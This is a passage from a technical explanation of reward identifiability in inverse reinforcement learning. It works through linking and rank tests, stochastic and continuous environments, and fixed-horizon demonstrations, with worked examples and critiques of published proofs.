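Sometimes the state includes the time, as in (warehouse, 3 pm), because the reward or the environment depends on it. If every action takes one hour, all successors of this state have the time 4 pm. Links therefore connect only states with the same time, so there is at least one group for each time step, which makes at least 24 groups with a 24-hour clock.

The observer can add a different constant to the rewards at each hour without changing any choices, since the agent will get to 4 pm whatever it does. From the record, the observer can learn that the agent prefers the warehouse to the office at 4 pm, but not that it prefers 4 pm to 9 am. This is a problem if the observer wants to predict when the agent would choose to work. If some actions take one hour and others take two, a single choice can lead to either 4 pm or 5 pm, and such choices depend on how the rewards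 at those hours compare.

The agent on the chessboard alternates between two sets of squares. Any periodic environment, in which the agent passes through several sets of states in a fixed rotation, fails the test in the same way. Cao and colleagues show that this ambiguity remains even when the observer sees the agent approach a fixed final step, a case that a later section covers.

Speed can have a similar effect. Consider a puck on a circular track with 10 positions and speeds from −2 to 2. At each step, the agent lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, within these limits, and the puck then moves by the new speed. From position 4 with speed 1, it can get to

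- position 4 with speed 0,
- position 5 with speed 1, or
- position 6 with speed 2.

When the puck moves from position 4, its new position minus its new speed is 4, whichever action the agent takes. The algorithm leaves the 50 states in 10 groups of five, one for each previous position. Subtracting γc from the reward at position 4 and adding c to the reward in every state whose previous position was 4 doesn't change the agent's choices.

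The environment fails the test even though the puck can come to rest and the agent can eventually reach every position at every speed. A moving puck that keeps its speed still changes position, so it does not stay in the same state. A stronger assumption would solve the problem: if the observer knows that the reward depends on position but not on speed, none of these changes to the reward are possible, since each one gives different rewards to different speeds at the same position.

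### Do standard benchmarks pass?

Researchers disagree about how demanding the condition is. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments can satisfy it, but they don't show how they checked. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents another inverse reinforcement learning method, calls the condition mild and makes the same claim about its own test environments. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it a strong requirement and leaves open whether two common types of benchmark, robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine and Atari video games, satisfy it.

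The puck example gives reason to doubt that the robot environments pass the test. Suppose a simulator first updates the speed of each part of a robot and then moves the part at its new speed. The old position then equals the new position minus the new speed times the length of the time step. If the state consists of positions and speeds, and the agent chooses a new action after every such step, the action can't affect this difference, so the environment fails. This doesn't settle the question for every benchmark, because a simulator may take several small steps per action, and the robot's contact with the ground complicates the forces. A game fails if its state includes a countdown, since no action changes the time shown in the next frame.

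### Reaching every state is not enough

It would be easy to assume that an environment passes if the agent can get from every state to every other. The four-state ring, the chessboard and the puck all meet this requirement and fail. A periodic environment fails for the reason above, but ruling out periodicity isn't enough either. The puck isn't periodic, and Cao and colleagues use an even smaller example in another part of their paper:

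- A leads to B or C.
- B leads to A.
- C leads to B.

The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can return to A in either two steps or three, so the states don't repeat in a fixed cycle. The algorithm links B with C because both can follow A. It doesn't link A with either, because only B leads to A and B leads nowhere else. Adding c to r(A) and subtracting γc from r(B), while keeping r(C) the same, changes none of the agent's choices, so those choices don't determine the reward. They do determine it if the observer sees how they change as the agent approaches a known last step, which is the setting of *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

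An environment can also pass when the agent can't reach every state from every other state. In the earlier example, the agent could either stay in a state or leave it for good. That state and the one the agent leaves for are still linked, because both are successors of the same state.

Fu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for decomposability, which is that the agent can get from every state to every other and can also stay in each state. Each state is then one of its own successors, so it is linked with every state it leads to, and these links connect the whole environment. Adding a stay action is therefore an obvious remedy, which a later section discusses.

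With one-way moves, however, it matters which state the agent can stay in. If it could stay in C in the example above, the successors of C would be B and C, which were already linked, and A would still be linked to neither. If it could stay in A or B, the environment would pass.

### States the demonstrator never reaches

Whether the agent can reach a state still matters because the test assumes that the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities everywhere, but the record contains only the states the agent visits. As Cao and colleagues note, the observer gets no information about the agent's actions in a state the agent can't reach, so the reward there remains unknown. Kang requires both coverage and connectivity of the transition graph to recover a state-only reward.

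If a robot can't enter a locked room in a warehouse, watching it in the rest of the building reveals nothing about its reward for being in that room. The observer should therefore first list the states that the agent can reach from where it starts, then run the algorithm on only those states. The agent can't leave this set, so the set is itself an environment, and the result applies to the rewards inside it.

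The observer sometimes learns the value of a state but not its reward. Suppose the agent often chooses whether to go to a state U, but the recording always stops when it arrives. From these choices, the observer can infer how V(U) compares with the values of the alternatives. To calculate r(U), the observer also needs to know what the agent does in U, because part of V(U) comes from what happens afterwards.

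A softmax agent eventually takes every action and so visits every reachable state, but this can take very long. If the only way into a state is a sequence of three actions that the agent takes 5 percent of the time each, it will reach the state about once in 8,000 attempts. The observer may then have no usable estimate of the choices there, in which case any link that depends on them is missing. The observer can therefore restrict step 2 of the algorithm to states with enough recorded visits. If a single group still remains, the values are determined up to a constant without the rare states' choices, and only the rewards of those states are missing.

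## Testing an environment with random transitions

When an action can lead to several different states, checking for links is not enough to show that the reward is determined. Linking is necessary because a function w that is constant within each group of linked states has the same average over next states under every action. But in some environments with random transitions, all states are linked and part of the reward is still undetermined. The observer then needs a stricter test that uses the transition probabilities, not just which moves are possible.

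### Where the linking proof breaks

Fu and colleagues state their Theorem 5.1 for all decomposable environments, including those with random transitions. According to the theorem, any state-only reward r' that produces the demonstrator's policy differs from the true reward r only by a constant, so it is disentangled.

The proof begins correctly. Both rewards give the same policy, so they differ by w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') for some function w. Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of w over next states must be the same for every action.

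Fu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that w must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If that were true, w would be constant, because the links connect all the states in the environment.

With deterministic transitions, the stronger conclusion is correct because each average is over only one state. With random transitions, two averages can be equal even though the values inside them differ. The lemma that Fu and colleagues prove just before the theorem is also correct, but it requires an equation that holds for each next state separately. We never get such an equation from the agent's choices, because the agent chooses between probability distributions over next states. Kang adds that it isn't enough for these distributions to vary with the action, since two different distributions can give a non-constant function the same average.

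The simplest counterexample comes from Cao and colleagues. Suppose the agent has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior contains no information about its reward. Requiring that linked states follow from two different actions doesn't repair the definition. If we add a second action with the same transition probabilities, the environment meets this requirement, but the agent's choices are still uninformative.

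### A gamble at even odds

The theorem can also fail when the actions have clearly different effects. Take an environment with three states and two actions that work the same way everywhere:

- Action a leads to state 1 or state 3, with probability 1/2 each.
- Action b leads to state 2.

All three states can follow state 1, so they are linked. Let w be k in state 1, zero in state 2 and −k in state 3. The average of w over next states is zero under both actions, so the observer can add k to r(1) and subtract k from r(3) without changing any choice.

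Since the actions have the same effects everywhere, the agent's prospects do not depend on its current state, and V(s) equals r(s) plus a constant. With λ = 1, the log-odds of a over b are

γ [(r(1) + r(3))/2 − r(2)]

in all three states. This is the only number that the observer can learn. An agent with rewards of 10, 0 and −10 takes each action half the time, and so does an agent with zero reward everywhere. Suppose the odds then change, so that a leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the agent with rewards of 10, 0 and −10 now takes a more than 99.9 percent of the time, while the other agent still picks at random.

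The difference matrix ΔT(a) shows the same problem. Each state contributes the row (1/2, −1, 1/2), so the matrix has rank 1, but the observer needs a rank of 2 to determine three values up to a constant.

### Nearly even odds

If the transition probabilities change only in state 1, so that action a leads back to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to state 3 with probability 0.4, the row for state 1 becomes (0.6, −1, 0.4). This raises the rank to 2, so the environment determines the reward up to a constant.

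The new information comes from comparing the agent's choices in state 1 with its choices in state 2. The log-odds in these states differ by 0.1γ[V(1) − V(3)], which is 0.09[V(1) − V(3)] for γ = 0.9. The observer divides this difference by 0.09 to find V(1) − V(3), so an error of 0.1 in the difference becomes an error of about 1.1 in V(1) − V(3).

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities, has 1,000 visits to each state, and sees the agent take both actions about equally often. The standard error of V(1) − V(3) is then about 0.86. The standard error is about 0.05 for the comparison that was already possible at even odds, between V(2) and the average of V(1) and V(3). To measure V(1) − V(3) equally well, the observer would need 300 times as much data.

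The matrix's singular values show this difference in advance. A small singular value means that a large change in V in the corresponding direction has only a small effect on the log-odds. The singular values here are about 2.1 for the comparison between state 2 and the other two states, about 0.12 for the comparison between states 1 and 3, and 0 for the constant functions, which never affect choices.

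In their Remark 4, Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value, which is about 18 here. A smaller ratio means the system is better conditioned, so it magnifies errors less. They make the remark about demonstrations from two environments, but note that it also applies to their later uniqueness results, including the one for state-only rewards.

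A yes-or-no rank test does not measure how much data the observer needs. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 in state 1, the environment also has rank 2 and passes, but the observer would need 10,000 times as much data as with 0.6 and 0.4.

### The rank test, step by step

With random transitions, the observer can check the condition in Corollary 3 as follows:

1. Keep only the states that the demonstrator can reach from where it starts, and group them by links, counting every next state that has positive probability. If more than one group remains, the environment does not determine the reward.
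2. Choose a reference action a0 and compute the difference matrix ΔT(a) for every other action.
3. Stack these matrices into one with n(k − 1) rows and n columns, and compute its singular values.
4. Count the zeros. If there is exactly one, the environment determines the reward up to a constant. Each further zero means one more undetermined number.
5. For each further zero, take the corresponding function w and compute w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a0) w(s'). The result is a change to the reward that the agent's choices can't reveal.
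6. Divide the largest singular value by the smallest nonzero one. A large ratio means that the observer will need a lot of data.

Step 1 is optional, since the matrix can also be used to find separate groups, but Step 1 requires much less computation. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 3,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which an ordinary computer can handle. For a grid with a million squares, the observer would need numerical methods for matrices that are mostly zeros.

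The count in step 4 is reliable only if the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose the observer estimates them for the even-odds gamble from 1,000 visits to each state, half of them with action a. The estimated chance of reaching state 1 has a standard error of about 0.022, so the estimates will differ slightly between states. The estimated matrix will almost certainly have rank 2, with a second singular value of around 0.04, although the true matrix has rank 1. An observer who trusted this rank would calculate V(1) − V(3) by dividing one sampling error by another.

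Singular values near the noise level should therefore count as zero. Even the value of 0.12 in the 0.6 and 0.4 example is only about three times the noise in a record of this size. If the observer knows that the same coin determines the outcome in every state, pooling the counts from all three states restores the correct rank.

Environments without structure rarely fail the test exactly. If the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous random distribution and there are at least two actions, the matrix has rank n − 1 with probability one. This may be why the gap in the proof did not show up in an experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which AIRL recovered the true reward in small environments with randomly drawn transitions. But the environments people care about have structure, and some common kinds of structure cause the test to fail.

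### Which reward terms are invisible

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, describes the invisible terms in a way that makes them easier to recognize. Batra studies a different problem, how much of the transition probabilities one can recover from an agent's best actions, and assumes the agent always takes a best action instead of choosing by softmax. The paper considers the state-only rewards under which every action is optimal in every state. The sum of two such rewards is another such reward, and adding one to any reward leaves the best actions unchanged.

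The same terms are invisible when the agent follows a softmax rule. If a reward term z makes every action equally good, its value function w satisfies z(s) = w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') for every action, which is the form of an invisible change. So a reward term is invisible if an agent that received only this term would be indifferent between all actions.

The observer can check a single hypothesis without analyzing the whole environment. To test whether the agent gets an extra reward z, the observer picks any fixed policy, computes the value h(s) of z under that policy, and checks whether, in each state, the average of h over next states is the same for every action. If it is, no amount of data from this environment can show whether the agent receives z. Batra gives this check for a reward for visiting one particular state, but the argument works for any state-only reward.

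In the even-odds gamble, suppose the policy always chooses b. A reward of 1 only in state 1 has h = (1, 0, 0), which averages 1/2 under a and 0 under b, so the agent's choices depend on this reward. If the agent also loses 1 in state 3, then h = (1, 0, −1), which averages zero under both actions, so the combined reward doesn't affect the agent's choices.

### Weather

A state often contains things that affect the agent but the agent can't influence, such as the weather, road traffic or market prices. Suppose each state consists of a place and the current weather, and the next hour's weather depends only on this hour's. If w depends only on the weather, its average over next states is the same whatever the agent does. The agent's behaviour therefore can't reveal any reward term that depends on the weather alone. Batra's description leads to the same conclusion, because an agent that cared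 only about the weather would be indifferent between all its actions.

For example, suppose an agent decides every hour whether to spend the next hour indoors or outdoors. The weather is sunny or rainy, and it stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.8. Each of the four states can follow any other, so all states are linked, but the difference matrix has rank 2 instead of 3.

Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose that an hour outdoors is worth 2 more than an hour indoors when it is sunny and 3 less when it rains. The agent then chooses to be outdoors in the next hour with probability 0.71 if it is sunny now and 0.14 if it is raining. Writing x for the advantage of being outdoors in sunshine and y for the advantage in rain, the observer has two equations:

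- 0.9 (0.8x + 0.2y) = 0.9
- 0.9 (0.2x + 0.8y) = −1.8

The solution, x = 2 and y = −3, is correct. The observer still can't tell whether the agent prefers a sunny hour indoors to a rainy hour indoors, because an agent that got an extra 100 in every sunny hour would make the same choices. This matters if the observer wants to predict whether the agent would pay to move to a sunnier city, since the agent with the extra reward would pay a great deal and the original one might not.

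With m kinds of weather, m − 1 numbers remain undetermined beyond the usual constant. The clock in the previous section causes the same ambiguity, but the linking test detects it there. Random weather links the sunny states with the rainy ones, so this environment passes the test despite the ambiguity.

If the agent slightly influences the weather, the environment may also pass the rank test. But if the choice of action changes the chance of rain only from 20 to 21 percent, the matrix has a very small singular value, and in practice the observer will learn almost nothing about how much the agent likes rain.

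### When linking is enough again

Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues also covers some environments with random transitions. It requires each state to have as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Under this condition, the environment determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

To see why, take a state with m possible next states and m independent actions. The average of w must equal the same number c under each action, which gives m independent equations for the m unknown values of w. Setting w = c at every next state solves them because probabilities sum to one, and no other solution exists because the equations are independent. With deterministic transitions, w is also the same at every next state, so the earlier proof applies here too. Deterministic environments always meet the condition, since each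 possible next state has its own action.

A robot on a grid moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in one of the other three directions at random. Away from the edges, it has four possible next squares and four independent actions, so the condition holds there. If the corollary's condition also holds at the edges, the observer can go back to counting groups. In this case, every move takes the robot to a square of the opposite color, as on a chessboard, so there are two groups and the reward is not determined.

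The result is different if the robot's wheels sometimes spin, so that it stays where it is 10 percent of the time, whichever direction it chooses, and otherwise moves as intended. It now has five possible next squares but only four actions, so Corollary 4 does not apply. Its own square and its neighbors can all follow the same state, which links black and white squares, so the environment passes the linking test.

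The rank test gives the opposite answer. The average of w after each action is 0.1 times its value on the robot's own square plus 0.9 times its value on the chosen neighbor. The first term is the same for every action, so the equations require only that all the neighbors of a square have the same w. White squares can therefore still have a different w from black squares. With γ = 0.9, the observer can add 0.91c to the reward of every white square and subtract 0.81c from every black one, for any constant c, without changing the robot's choices.

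Bumping into walls merged the colors because the agent could choose between staying and moving. This robot stays by chance, with the same probability under every action. If the wheels spun 20 percent of the time uphill and 10 percent elsewhere, a robot beside a slope could again affect its chance of staying by choosing its direction. The colors would then merge, although the observer would need much more data to compare them.

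The condition in Corollary 4 is hard to meet. If noise can push the agent into any of 100 states, every state needs 100 independent actions. An environment that fails the condition may still determine the reward, as the gamble with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 does with three possible next states and only two actions. To check such an environment, the observer can count links only from the states that meet the condition. If these links connect all the states, the environment determines the reward. Otherwise, the observer has to use the rank test.

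### A rank condition on the average transition matrix

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different rank condition as a replacement for linking. They average the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's policy to get a matrix P with entries P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s'|s,a). They argue that AIRL can recover a disentangled reward if rank(P − I) = n − 1, where I is the identity matrix. Random transitions cause a separate problem for AIRL's classifier, which a later section covers.

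Their derivation starts from the same equation as the proof by Fu and colleagues. Let b be the difference between the learned reward and the true one, and let f be the unknown function, which is −w in the notation used here. Averaging the equation over the policy gives b = (γP − I)f. Zhang and colleagues then consider (γP − I)f = 0 and argue that, as γ approaches 1, the rank condition leaves only constant solutions.

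This argument has two problems. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so the equation with zero on the right has only the solution f = 0, whatever the environment. More seriously, the right side is the unknown difference b, and setting it to zero assumes that the learned reward is already correct. If b can be anything, every f solves the averaged equation for some b, so the equation does not rule out any f. This happens because averaging over the policy removes the comparisons between actions, which contained the information.

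The condition rank(P − I) = n − 1 holds exactly when there is a single set of states that the agent eventually enters and never leaves, while continuing to visit every state in it. For a softmax agent, this happens whenever it can get from any state to any other, which is not enough to determine the reward, as shown in the previous section. For example, if S leads to A or B and both lead back to S, the condition holds, but the observer can't compare the reward in S with the rewards in A and B.

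The condition can also fail when the environment determines the reward. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the agent never leaves state 1 or state 3 once it is there, and moves from state 2 to each of the three states with probability 1/3. Here rank(P − I) is 1 instead of 2. According to them, this environment satisfies the linking condition, but AIRL can't recover a disentangled reward in it.

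Whether they are right depends on what produces the probabilities of 1/3. If chance alone moves the agent, its choices contain no information and the conclusion is correct. But suppose the agent has three actions in state 2, each leading with certainty to a different state, and takes each a third of the time. The transitions are then deterministic and all states are linked, so by Corollary 4 the environment determines the reward. The equal probabilities show that all three states have the same value.

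Both versions of the example have the same matrix P, but only one determines the reward, so no condition on P alone can be correct. The table compares the three tests on the environments discussed so far.

| Environment | All states linked? | Rank of the difference matrix (rank needed) | rank(P − I) = n − 1? | Reward determined up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, three states, every move possible | Yes | 0 (2) | Yes | No |
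| Gamble at even odds | Yes | 1 (2) | Yes | No |
| Gamble with odds of 0.6 and 0.4 in state 1 | Yes | 2 (2) | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Indoors or outdoors in changing weather | Yes | 2 (3) | Yes | No |
| S leads to A or B, which lead back to S | No | 1 (2) | Yes | No |
| Example from Zhang and colleagues, agent chooses the move | Yes | 2 (2) | No | Yes |
| Example from Zhang and colleagues, chance chooses the move | Yes | 0 (2) | No | No |

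Zhang and colleagues say that nobody can test their condition in practice because the dynamics are unknown, but that real environments are very likely to satisfy it because complexity and noise make exact linear relationships rare. This argument applies only partly to the difference matrix. Complexity helps if the actions really have different effects in different states, but noise in the data raises the rank of the estimated matrix without giving the observer any information about the agent.

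### Continuous states

If the state is continuous, such as a robot's position along a track, there is no finite matrix whose rank the observer could compute. Cao and colleagues expect their results to extend to continuous settings with some technical care. Kang states the uniqueness condition in a form that allows continuous states and calls it a completeness condition, a term from statistics. A family of distributions is complete if the only function that averages to zero under all of them is the zero function.

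If w has the same average c under every action, then w − c averages to zero under every action. So if the next-state distributions for all the actions available in some state form a complete family, w must equal c everywhere.

Additive control with Gaussian noise meets this condition. Suppose the robot chooses a real number a and moves from s to s + a + σZ, where Z is standard normal. The average of w over next states is then a blurred copy of w evaluated at s + a. Since the robot can choose any a, this average is the same for every action only if the blurred copy is constant.

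We can think of w as a sum of waves of different wavelengths. Gaussian blurring multiplies a wave of length L by exp(−2π²σ²/L²), which is small for short waves but never zero. So for bounded w, the blurred copy is constant only if w is constant, and the environment determines the reward up to a constant. This holds even if the robot can choose a only from a short interval, because the blurred function is so smooth that if it is constant on an interval, it is constant everywhere.

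The shape of the noise matters. Suppose it is uniform between −1 and 1 instead of Gaussian. The function sin(πs) repeats every 2 units and averages to zero over any window of width 2. Its expected value is therefore zero wherever the robot aims, so adding it to the reward changes none of the robot's choices. This is a continuous version of the gamble at even odds.

The number of actions matters too. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the robot can only step 1 unit left or right. The average landing points are 2 units apart, and sin(πs) repeats every 2 units, so its average is the same under both actions. An observer therefore can't tell whether the track has alternating good and bad stripes, each one unit wide. If the robot can also stay in place, the observer can detect these stripes, but not stripes half as wide. If the robot could stay in place or move right by 1 or by √2, the observer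 could detect any stripes, because a continuous function that repeats at both distances must be constant.

Even when the condition holds, the observer can't recover fine detail in practice. With σ = 1, blurring leaves 82 percent of the amplitude of a wave 10 units long but only 0.7 percent for one 2 units long. To recover the short wave, the observer must magnify it about 140 times, which also magnifies any errors in the log-odds. These errors end up in the reward because its formula contains the unblurred V(s). With a realistic amount of data, the observer can find a broad high-reward region, but not a spot much narrower than the noise in the robot's movements.

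## Demonstrations with a fixed, known end

In an endless task, an observer cannot detect a change to the reward if what it adds at one step cancels, after discounting, with what it subtracts at another. A fixed end prevents this cancellation. For the puck on the circular track, the observer could subtract γc from the reward at position 4 and add c to the reward at every state the puck can enter from there. If the task stops while the puck is at position 4, the agent loses γc and never receives c. An agent with the changed reward therefore steers away from position 4 near the end, while an agent with the original reward has no such reason to avoid it.

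Suppose that the agent makes exactly L decisions, at steps t = 0 to L − 1, and that the state it ends in is worth g(s), which the observer knows. Cao and colleagues give each step its own value function V_t, with V_L = g. The identity between choices and values becomes

λ log π_t(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') − V_t(s).

When the end is fixed and known, the choice probabilities depend on how many steps are left but the reward r does not, so the same r has to satisfy a new set of equations at every step. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, 20 decisions give up to 600 independent choice probabilities, compared with 30 in an endless task.

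### What the observer learns from whole paths

If transitions are deterministic, we can multiply the equation for step t by γ^t and add up the equations along any path. The values cancel in pairs, which leaves

Σ_t γ^t λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) + γ^L g(s_L) − V_0(s_0).

Because the observer knows the left side and g, the agent's choices determine the discounted total reward of every path from a given start, up to the constant V_0(s_0) that all these paths share.

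Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon define two levels of identifiability in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An environment is weakly identifiable if the agent's behavior determines the total reward along each path, up to a constant for each start state. It is strongly identifiable if the behavior determines the reward of every state-action pair up to a single constant. By their Theorem 1, every environment with deterministic transitions and one start state is weakly identifiable.

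The observer needs enough different paths to recover individual rewards from their totals. Kim and colleagues use a matrix with a row for each path and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the path visits the pair. Without discounting, a weakly identifiable environment with one start state is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank of this matrix equals the number of pairs.

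### Coverage and periods

Listing all the paths is impractical, so Kim and colleagues look for a property of the environment that guarantees enough of them. They draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can follow the first. The graph is coverable if, for some number T0, the agent can start at one particular point and reach every point in exactly T0 steps.

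Suppose the agent can get from every point to every other. Then, by Theorem 2, a coverable, weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable for any horizon of at least 2T0. If the graph isn't coverable, the environment isn't strongly identifiable for any horizon.

For such connected graphs, being coverable is the same as being aperiodic, which means that no number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. If there are round trips of 2 and 3 steps, for example, the agent can combine them to use up any larger number of steps and then reach any state at the required time. One state where the agent can stay is enough, because staying is a round trip of one step. The puck passes because it can remain at rest, although it fails the linking test. The four-state ring and the chessboard without walls are periodic, so they still fail.

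The test for connected graphs uses an algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977 for finding the period of a graph. The observer can carry it out as follows:

1. Label each point with its distance d from some starting point.
2. For each arrow from u to v, compute d(u) + 1 − d(v).
3. Take the greatest common divisor of these numbers. The environment passes if it is 1.

The test's running time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of arrows. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and deterministic transitions there are 16,000 arrows, so the test needs very little time or memory.

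If the agent can't get from every state to every other, Kim and colleagues test coverage directly. They raise the transition matrix between the |V| state-action pairs to the power |V|² and check that the rows for the possible starts contain no zeros. This takes time of order |V|³ log |V| and memory of order |V|². The same example needs about 24 multiplications of 4,000 × 4,000 matrices. If the rows contain no zeros, the reward is identifiable at some horizon. It may still be identifiable if they do, because coverage isn't necessary in this case.

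### Random transitions

Weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. In the counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the agent chooses actions uniformly even though one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. They leave open how to test for weak identifiability with random transitions.

Cao and colleagues give two conditions for the stronger property, identifying the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant. An environment has full access at horizon L if every state is possible when the agent makes its last decision. This matters because the last decision is the easiest to interpret. The value of what follows is g, which the observer knows, so

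r(s,a) = λ log π_{L−1}(a|s) + V_{L−1}(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s').

The only unknown on the right is V_{L−1}(s). Any two rewards that explain the choices therefore differ by a function of the state alone, even if both depend on actions. By their Theorem 3, the observer can't determine the reward in an environment that never has full access.

The second condition, full action rank, concerns the remaining n unknowns. For any plan the agent could follow, the observer can compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Substituting the formula for r into the equations for earlier steps and adding them up gives one equation per plan:

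V_0(s_0) = Σ_s (expected discounted visits to s) × V_{L−1}(s) + a known number.

The environment has full action rank if the lists of visits for different plans span all n dimensions. The equations then determine V_{L−1} up to a constant. With full access, the reward is determined up to a constant if the environment has full action rank and undetermined otherwise (Theorem 4).

The second half of the theorem needs care, because the definition uses plans that fix every action in advance. Suppose the agent starts in state 0, where actions a and b each lead to X or Y with probability 1/2 and c stays in 0. From X or Y, action a stays, b switches to the other one and c returns to 0. No fixed sequence of actions gives more expected visits to X than to Y, so the rank is at most 2 instead of 3. But an agent in X with two decisions left can stay there or move to Y, and its choice shows how the rewards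 of X and Y compare. The theorem is correct if plans may react to the state the agent reaches. A footnote elsewhere in the paper allows for this by treating each rule from states to actions as a single action.

### How long the task has to be

Corollary 1 of Cao and colleagues gives horizons that are long enough when transitions are deterministic and the discount is positive. Let d be the largest number of steps needed to reach any state from the start.

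- If the agent can stay in the start state, L ≥ d + 1 is enough.
- If there are round trips from the start whose lengths R and R' have no common factor, L ≥ d + RR' is enough.

On a 10 × 10 grid where the agent starts in a corner and stays put when it walks into a wall, d is 18, so 19 decisions are enough. Corollary 2 extends these bounds to random transitions. It assumes the same demanding condition on independent actions under which linking is enough in endless tasks.

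These results cover rewards that depend on actions, so they are also sufficient for state-only rewards.

### The condition for state-only rewards

For state-only rewards we can derive the condition directly. Assume that every state can occur at every step, and add δ(s) to the reward. Let w_t be the resulting change in V_t. The agent's choices stay the same only if, for every action a in every state s,

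w_t(s) = δ(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w_{t+1}(s'), with w_L = 0.

At the last decision, w equals δ. One step earlier, the average of δ over next states must be the same for every action. If δ_1(s) is this average, then w_{L−2} = δ + γδ_1. One step before that, the average of δ + γδ_1 must be the same for every action. The average of δ already is, so the average of δ_1 must be too.

Continuing the argument backwards shows that δ is invisible exactly when the agent's actions don't affect the expected value of δ at any point from 1 to L − 1 steps ahead. An agent that received only δ would then be indifferent between its actions at every step.

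In an endless task, the observer has only a one-step condition on w. With a fixed, known end, the condition applies to δ itself and repeats for each further step. If the environment passes the rank test, the first condition forces δ to be constant, so two decisions are enough. Otherwise, each further condition either removes some of the remaining functions or removes none, in which case no later condition will remove any either. At most n − 1 conditions are useful, so in principle decisions beyond the nth add nothing.

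A known end never makes the reward harder to determine. If a change δ to the reward meets all the conditions, then w = δ + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + … has the same average under every action, and putting w into the formula for endless tasks gives back δ. So demonstrations of an endless task could not reveal δ either.

With full access, this condition is also enough to determine rewards that depend on actions, because the ambiguity left after the last decision is a function of the state. The observer therefore doesn't need to assume that the reward is state-only, and can test whether it is by comparing actions at the last decision.

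When transitions are deterministic, the observer can extend the algorithm that merges linked states into groups. After the usual merging, if members of one group lead to different groups, the observer merges those different groups, and repeats this until the members of each group all lead to the same group. The reward is determined if only one group remains.

The assumption that every state can occur at every step rarely holds at the start of a task. If every state can occur at every step from t0 on, the observer can apply the condition to the last L − t0 decisions.

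### An environment that the end rescues

In Example 1 of Cao and colleagues, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. In an endless task, this environment fails the linking test, and adding (−γk, k, (1−γ)k) to the rewards of A, B and C, for any k, leaves the demonstrator's choices unchanged.

Now suppose that the task ends and g is zero. B and C are the possible next states from A, so the one-step condition requires δ(B) = δ(C). Two steps from A, the agent is in A if it went through B and in B if it went through C, so δ(A) must equal δ(B). Therefore δ is constant and the reward is determined.

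Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.5. With k = 1, the alternative rewards are 0.1, 1 and 0.6. The table shows how often an agent in A goes to B.

| Decisions left, including this one | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| No end | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The observer can calculate the reward from the second and third rows. With two decisions left, the log-odds of B over C are 0.9 × (r(B) − r(C)) = −0.45, so B pays 0.5 less than C. With three left, the log-odds are

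0.9 × [r(B) − r(C) + 0.9 × (r(A) + log 2 − r(B))] = 0.92,

where log 2 is the entropy bonus for the last choice in A. Solving this shows that A pays 1 more than B.

Both columns approach 0.56 as the number of decisions left grows, so an observer who sees only the early part of each long episode is in almost the same position as in the endless case.

The horizon bounds are larger than necessary here. All three states are possible from step 3 on, and the condition needs three decisions after that, so L = 6 is enough. Corollary 1 gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues gives 11, since T0 is 5 and their horizon of 10 includes an extra decision.

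A known end does not narrow down the reward in the environment where S leads to A or B and both lead back to S. The one-step condition gives δ(A) = δ(B), but the agent returns to S every second step whatever it chooses, so it can't change how often it collects the reward there or whether the task ends there. With or without a known end, the observer can therefore add one number to r(S) and another to both r(A) and r(B) without changing the predicted behavior.

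### What a deadline can and cannot reveal

A deadline can separate the two explanations of the maze, in which the agent either loses 1 for each step before the goal or receives 100 for reaching it. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.99, and the agent is next to the goal with two decisions left. If it loses 1 per step, moving to the goal avoids a single loss of 1, so it prefers the goal to another square by odds of about 2.7 to 1. If it receives 100 at the goal, the log-odds are 99 and it practically always goes there.

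Some ambiguities remain no matter when the demonstration ends. In the changing-weather example, the agent's actions don't affect the expected amount of sunshine several hours ahead, so the observer still can't tell whether the agent likes sunshine. The reward in the even-odds gamble also stays undetermined, because every action leads to the same expected value of the undetermined term at every later step.

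Demonstrations from the robot whose wheels spin 10 percent of the time, whichever direction it chooses, still can't show how white squares compare with black ones. If a few squares are muddy and the wheels spin 20 percent of the time there, the robot's direction doesn't affect its chance of staying where it is now, so the environment still fails the rank test. But the direction does affect whether the robot will be on mud at the next step, and therefore its chance of being on a white square the step after. With a known end, this is enough to compare the colors.

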